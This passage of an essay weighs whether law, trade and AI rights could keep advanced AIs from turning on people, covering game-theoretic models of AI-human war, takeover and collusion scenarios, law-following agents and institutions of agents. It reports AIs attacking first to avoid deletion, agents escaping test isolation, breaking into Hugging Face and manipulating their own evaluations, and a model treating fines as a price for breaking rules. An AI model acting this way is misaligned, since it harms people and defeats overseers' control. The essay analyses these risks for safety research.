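The economist Robin Hanson is more hopeful. He wrote *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) after a workshop where two dozen experts mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values. Hanson asks readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. Most would look for a place where they could trade their skills for things they liked, without much fear of theft or violence, rather than choose by a survey of the inhabitants' values. He thinks people should judge robots the same way, and care most about whether people and robots live under a law that both accept.

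As long as robots are not much more capable than people, both can gain from trade. Once robots are vastly more capable, people will have little to sell and will resemble retirees living abroad on their savings, who depend on the locals' respect for property. Hanson expects robots to need law to keep the peace among themselves, and hopes the same law will cover people. *Chalmers Reply #2*, a later post by Hanson, explains why robots might not drop the law's protections for people. If courts had long enforced pensions and bequests as ordinary contracts, anyone who broke them would risk undermining the contracts that the robots' own economy relied on.

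Hanson's argument requires that robots need the law and can't withdraw it from people while keeping it for themselves. A reader of the 2009 post objected that engineers who could make robots obey the law could presumably give them other good values too, but the argument doesn't require robots to value the law.

### Making peace pay

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, express a similar hope as a game-theoretic model. They consider AIs that can carry out long plans, have goals that conflict with people's, and could win or lose a fight with humanity. Under present law, such an AI belongs to the company that made it, which has good reason to delete or retrain it if a replacement would serve the company better. An AI that expects this has reason to attack first. In the game, each side can either attack, by trying to disable the other permanently, or leave the other alone.

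| | People attack | People leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, people 0 |
| AIs leave people alone | AIs 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each instead of the 3,000 they would each get from peace. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects to be deleted and has nothing more to lose.

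A legal right not to be deleted helps only sometimes. Suppose people respond to it by exploiting AIs instead of destroying them, so that an obedient AI gets 1,500 and people get 3,500. The AI then does better by obeying than by fighting, which would get it 1,000, and people do better by exploiting the AI than by leaving it alone, which would get them 3,000. But these payoffs are a split of the 5,000 that people would have gained by attacking alone. If a lone attack had been worth only 3,999, no split could have given AIs more than 1,000 and people more than 3,000. The peace would also depend on the exploitation, because an AI could get 5,000 by attacking people who left it alone.

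Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue over wrongful harm. A contract in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy each other would be worthless, because there might be no court left to enforce it. But an AI could design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and a court could make either side pay for a breach. In their model, each completed trade gives each side a payoff of 3, and they can trade again. After 1,667 trades, each has earned more than the 5,000 it could have taken by force.

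This calculation treats a payoff in the distant future as equal to one today. Salib and Goldstein write that allowing for delay would generally just mean more trades, but that isn't always true, because an endless series of shrinking payoffs can have a small total. If δ is the value today of a dollar that arrives one trade later, peace pays only when

3 ÷ (1 − δ) > 5,000

which requires δ to be above 0.9994. With the 0.9 from the boycott example, an endless series of trades would be worth only 30. Frequent trade solves the problem. If a year's delay takes 10% off a payoff's value, 176 trades a year are enough, and Salib and Goldstein imagine many billions of agreements. Still, the result requires people to have plenty to sell for a long time.

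Each side must also trust the other. A side that expects an attack does better to attack, which gives it 1,000 instead of nothing, so war remains a stable outcome. Let *V* be the total value of continued trade and *p* the chance that the other side attacks. Trading is the better choice when

(1 − *p*)(*V* − 5,000) > 1,000*p*

If *V* is 5,100, even a 10% chance of an attack is too high, but if *V* is 10,000, a side can tolerate a chance of up to 83%. This is one reason Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights before AIs are dangerous. People would then be giving up profits they could have kept, which is better evidence of good intentions than a promise.

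Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious conflict in Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims. In another study, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But trade doesn't always prevent war. The European powers traded heavily with one another before 1914, and Salib and Goldstein list the First World War among the wars arguably caused by fear of a rising rival, which AIs would also be.

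### When people have less to offer

Peace of this kind lasts only while AIs want something from people or have reason to fear them. AIs might want human labor even after they become better than people at every task. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she pays a slower accountant $300 to do it. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers, because controlling robots would use chips it could put to more valuable use.

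The argument fails if the AI is short of energy instead, because people need energy to live. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would have reason to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". Even when AIs want human labor, the pay may not cover food and rent, and an AI may value the land the workers live on more than their work.

Fear of a costly war can also keep the peace, but possibly on poor terms for people. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side could expect 40% from a war, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gave them more. But if AIs had a 95% chance of winning, they could expect 76% and people only 4%. A deal that both sides preferred to war could then leave people with between 4% and 24% of the world's resources.

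The proposed rights could hasten this decline by letting AIs grow rich and buy computing power, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein would therefore pair the rights with duties, such as a ban on AIs improving their own abilities without human oversight. They would base the penalty for a breach on how much the breach helped the AI escape control, since it might not yet have harmed anyone. They would also deny AIs the right to privacy and the right to copy themselves freely. The A-corp, which they helped to design, would add human owners as a further check. These safeguards work only while people can still enforce them.

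### Hens, mice and Hume

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply to hopes like Hanson's in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They say a society of AIs may never form, because one AI could get far ahead of its rivals or several could combine into one. Even if a society forms, its members could respect one another's property while taking ours. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a farmer taking eggs from a hen, which leads nobody to conclude that he will steal from his neighbors.

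AIs might also be able to inspect one another's minds before making a deal, or jointly build a new AI that they all trusted to carry it out. People could not take part, because they could not tell a trustworthy design from a fraudulent one. AIs would then have a practical reason to make agreements only with each other.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare a world where people still own nearly everything to a city whose laws let mice own most of the property and make all the big decisions. They expect the humans in that city would end up with the power regardless of the laws.

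David Hume made a similar argument in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined rational creatures living among people but too weak to ever make anyone feel their resentment. He thought people should treat such creatures gently but would not owe them justice, and that the creatures could not own property. In his view, rules of property exist because they are useful to people who have to take one another into account.

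Hume's creatures are a better comparison than hens, because a hen cannot sign a contract, bring a lawsuit or explain what someone owes it. People can do these things, but Hume argues that these abilities don't matter without power. Salib and Goldstein largely agree, because they accept that an AI with nothing to fear or gain from people would not cooperate with them. They differ from Yudkowsky and Soares mainly over how powerful an AI would have to be to reach that point.

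Human law protects some people who have almost no power, including infants and the very old. This counts against Hume's claim, but the reasons for protecting them may not apply to AIs. Most adults care about some child and expect to grow old, whereas no AI will grow old as a human. But an AI may expect newer models to overtake it. If it cares about its own future, it has an interest in a law that protects the obsolete, and the same law could protect people. This seems the most promising version of Hanson's retirement analogy.

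Hume also noticed that the powerful do not always act together. He wrote that men, when united, were strong enough to keep women from owning any property, and in many countries did so, but that women could usually "break the confederacy" and share in society's rights.

### The price of a precedent

Katja Grace's *Might law save us from uncaring AI* explains why AIs might also fail to unite against people. Grace describes law as a commitment by a very large group to defend anyone whom a smaller group tries to dominate. An AI that wanted to rob people would have to recruit a majority before those who would punish it found out. Each recruit would also have to consider that one successful robbery would make another easier to organize, and that the recruit might be the next victim.

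Fear of setting a precedent could protect people who own a small share of all wealth, but would do much less for people who own most of it. Suppose 100 equally rich AIs hold 99% of all wealth and people hold 1%. Dividing up people's property would make each AI about 1% richer. An AI that wanted the highest expected wealth would therefore refuse if the precedent gave it more than about a 1% chance of losing everything. If people held half of all wealth, taking it would double each AI's wealth, and the AI would accept a risk of almost 50%. Hanson expected people to have only a "comfortable if not central place".

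The historical evidence is mixed. Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Pieter Emmer on Portugal, where the Inquisition seized the assets of merchants it suspected of secretly practicing Judaism. Lenders could not recover their money from a merchant in prison, so foreigners became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants in general. Robbing a minority damaged trade for everyone, as Grace's argument would predict, but this didn't stop the Inquisition.

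Grace thinks the greatest danger is an obvious line between groups. If AIs rob humans and everyone expects them to stop there, no AI has to fear being next. Grace therefore hopes for many kinds of robots and human-robot mixtures, with trade and friendship among them and people, so that no boundary stands out. By this reasoning, it would be a mistake to give people and AIs separate laws or legal systems.

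This is a strong reason not to let agents build a legal order entirely of their own. It is also a problem for Salib and Goldstein's proposal, which gives AIs fewer rights than people and so writes the distinction between the two into law. Even without such a law, AIs may draw that distinction themselves if they can verify one another's honesty but not ours.

AIs could ruin people without breaking the law. A reader of *Chalmers Reply #2* imagined 100 trillion AIs voting to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it corrodes metal. The AIs would supply oxygen free to people already alive and charge later generations the market price. Grace thinks a law that lets the majority rob a minority defeats the purpose of law. But a court that simply applied the statutes would have to enforce such a law.

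### Agents that obey human law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers build agents to obey human law from the start, rather than wait for AIs to find the law useful. The law would impose duties directly on agents without having to give them rights, which avoids most of the objections to legal personality. An agent would be loyal to its principal within the law and would refuse illegal orders.

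*Law-Following AI* contrasts a law-following AI with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would be bad for its principal. A drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit obeys the law for the same kind of reason. Some current models behave similarly, as Gemini did in Okamoto's experiments when it treated a small fine as the price of breaking a rule.

Suppose a city official tells an agent to cancel the housing benefits of everyone who signed a petition against the mayor. A law-following agent would look up the rules on benefits and free speech, check for recent rulings and consult a lawyer if the answer was unclear. This order is plainly illegal, so the agent would refuse. A henchman would estimate the chance that someone would sue and win, and might go ahead.

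O'Keefe and colleagues think the case for law-following AI agents is strongest in government. Officials and the state are often immune from lawsuits, so the threat of damages does little to restrain them. Human staff sometimes refuse illegal orders, and replacing them with AI agents that obey such orders would remove that protection.

The agent wouldn't have to obey every law perfectly. Central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law matter more than specialized rules. The agent could also take some actions that might turn out to be illegal, because otherwise it might refuse ordinary business whenever the law was uncertain. Earlier proposals relied on programmers to translate a few rules into code, but current models can read statutes and judgments directly.

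Governments could require proof that an agent follows the law before anyone uses it in a sensitive job. They could also fine those who deploy henchmen, and find technical ways to keep henchmen off large computing systems.

An agent with duties but no rights would have nothing to lose from a penalty. That does not defeat this proposal, because an agent trained to follow the law would obey even if it expected no penalty. But if that training failed, the agent would have no reason of its own to obey. Rights and penalties could therefore serve as a second safeguard.

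Law-following also depends on engineers being able to give an AI a reliable motive, a requirement Hanson hoped to avoid. An agent could obey every law and still gather enough wealth and influence to change the law. People who took over a legislature could also change what every law-following agent was willing to do. O'Keefe and colleagues consider law a more legitimate standard for AI than a chosen set of values, because elected legislatures make it. This argument is persuasive where elections are free and courts can strike down abuses.

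### Institutions that people can overrule

A group of agents can develop aims that nobody gave to any of its members. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) begins with the agents that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another during tests, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up tasks and developed shared conventions. About 700 of them took part in the break-in. In effect, they had built a rudimentary institution and used it to manipulate their own evaluations.

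Törnberg sets out seven principles for institutions made up of agents, using scientific publishing as the main example. The last column of the table below applies them to the translation marketplace.

| Principle | In a journal run by agents | In the translation marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution in return for benefits | Operators earn the right to submit papers by reviewing others | Sellers help to check other sellers' deliveries |
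| Authority open to challenge | Editors record their reasons, and independent appeals can overturn decisions | The shop owner can appeal to someone outside the agents' court |
| Separate functions | Reviewers judge whether a finding is sound, and others decide how much attention it deserves | Whoever earns commission from sellers does not decide disputes |
| Independent views | Reviewers come from different operators and, if possible, model families | Judges do not all run on the seller's model |
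| Criticism and correction | New evidence can change the standing of a published claim | The court reopens similar cases when it finds an error |
| Human direction | People set research goals, and agents choose the methods | People decide what the rules are for and which risks are acceptable |
| Learning and revision | Researchers compare different rules on matched groups of agents | The marketplace tries a new rule on some trades before adopting it |

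Human direction does the most to keep such an institution answerable to people. People would decide its purposes without having to approve every verdict, and an identifiable person or organization would answer for each agent. Törnberg adds that those in charge must answer to the people the institution affects. Otherwise, a marketplace owner could claim to provide human direction while telling the court to favor the sellers who paid the most commission.

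Reserving final authority for people draws the kind of line between people and AIs that Grace advised against, and if AIs became far more powerful, the arrangement would start to resemble the city run by mice. One compromise would be for people and agents to use the same courts and contract law, while people kept control of legislation and final appeals. People would then be ordinary parties in most cases, and AIs would rarely have reason to think of them as a separate class.

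The principles come from research on human institutions, and Törnberg regards them as hypotheses to test on agents. MoltJournal, an experimental journal that Törnberg designed and runs, applies five of them. Such experiments can measure whether agents keep to the goals people set, but not whether those goals are legitimate.

A court of agents might still side with agents over people. AI judges may prefer machine-written statements to human ones, but preferring the style does not mean they are loyal to the author. The Hugging Face break-in is more worrying because hundreds of agents put a shared aim ahead of what people had asked them to do.

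The marketplace could test its judges for bias by giving them the same disputes twice, changing only whether the complainant is described as a person or an agent. It could also let anyone in a dispute with an agent take the case to a human judge, and charge the cost to the agents' operators. If people came to distrust the agents' court, more of them would choose a human judge, which would give the operators a financial reason to make the court fair.
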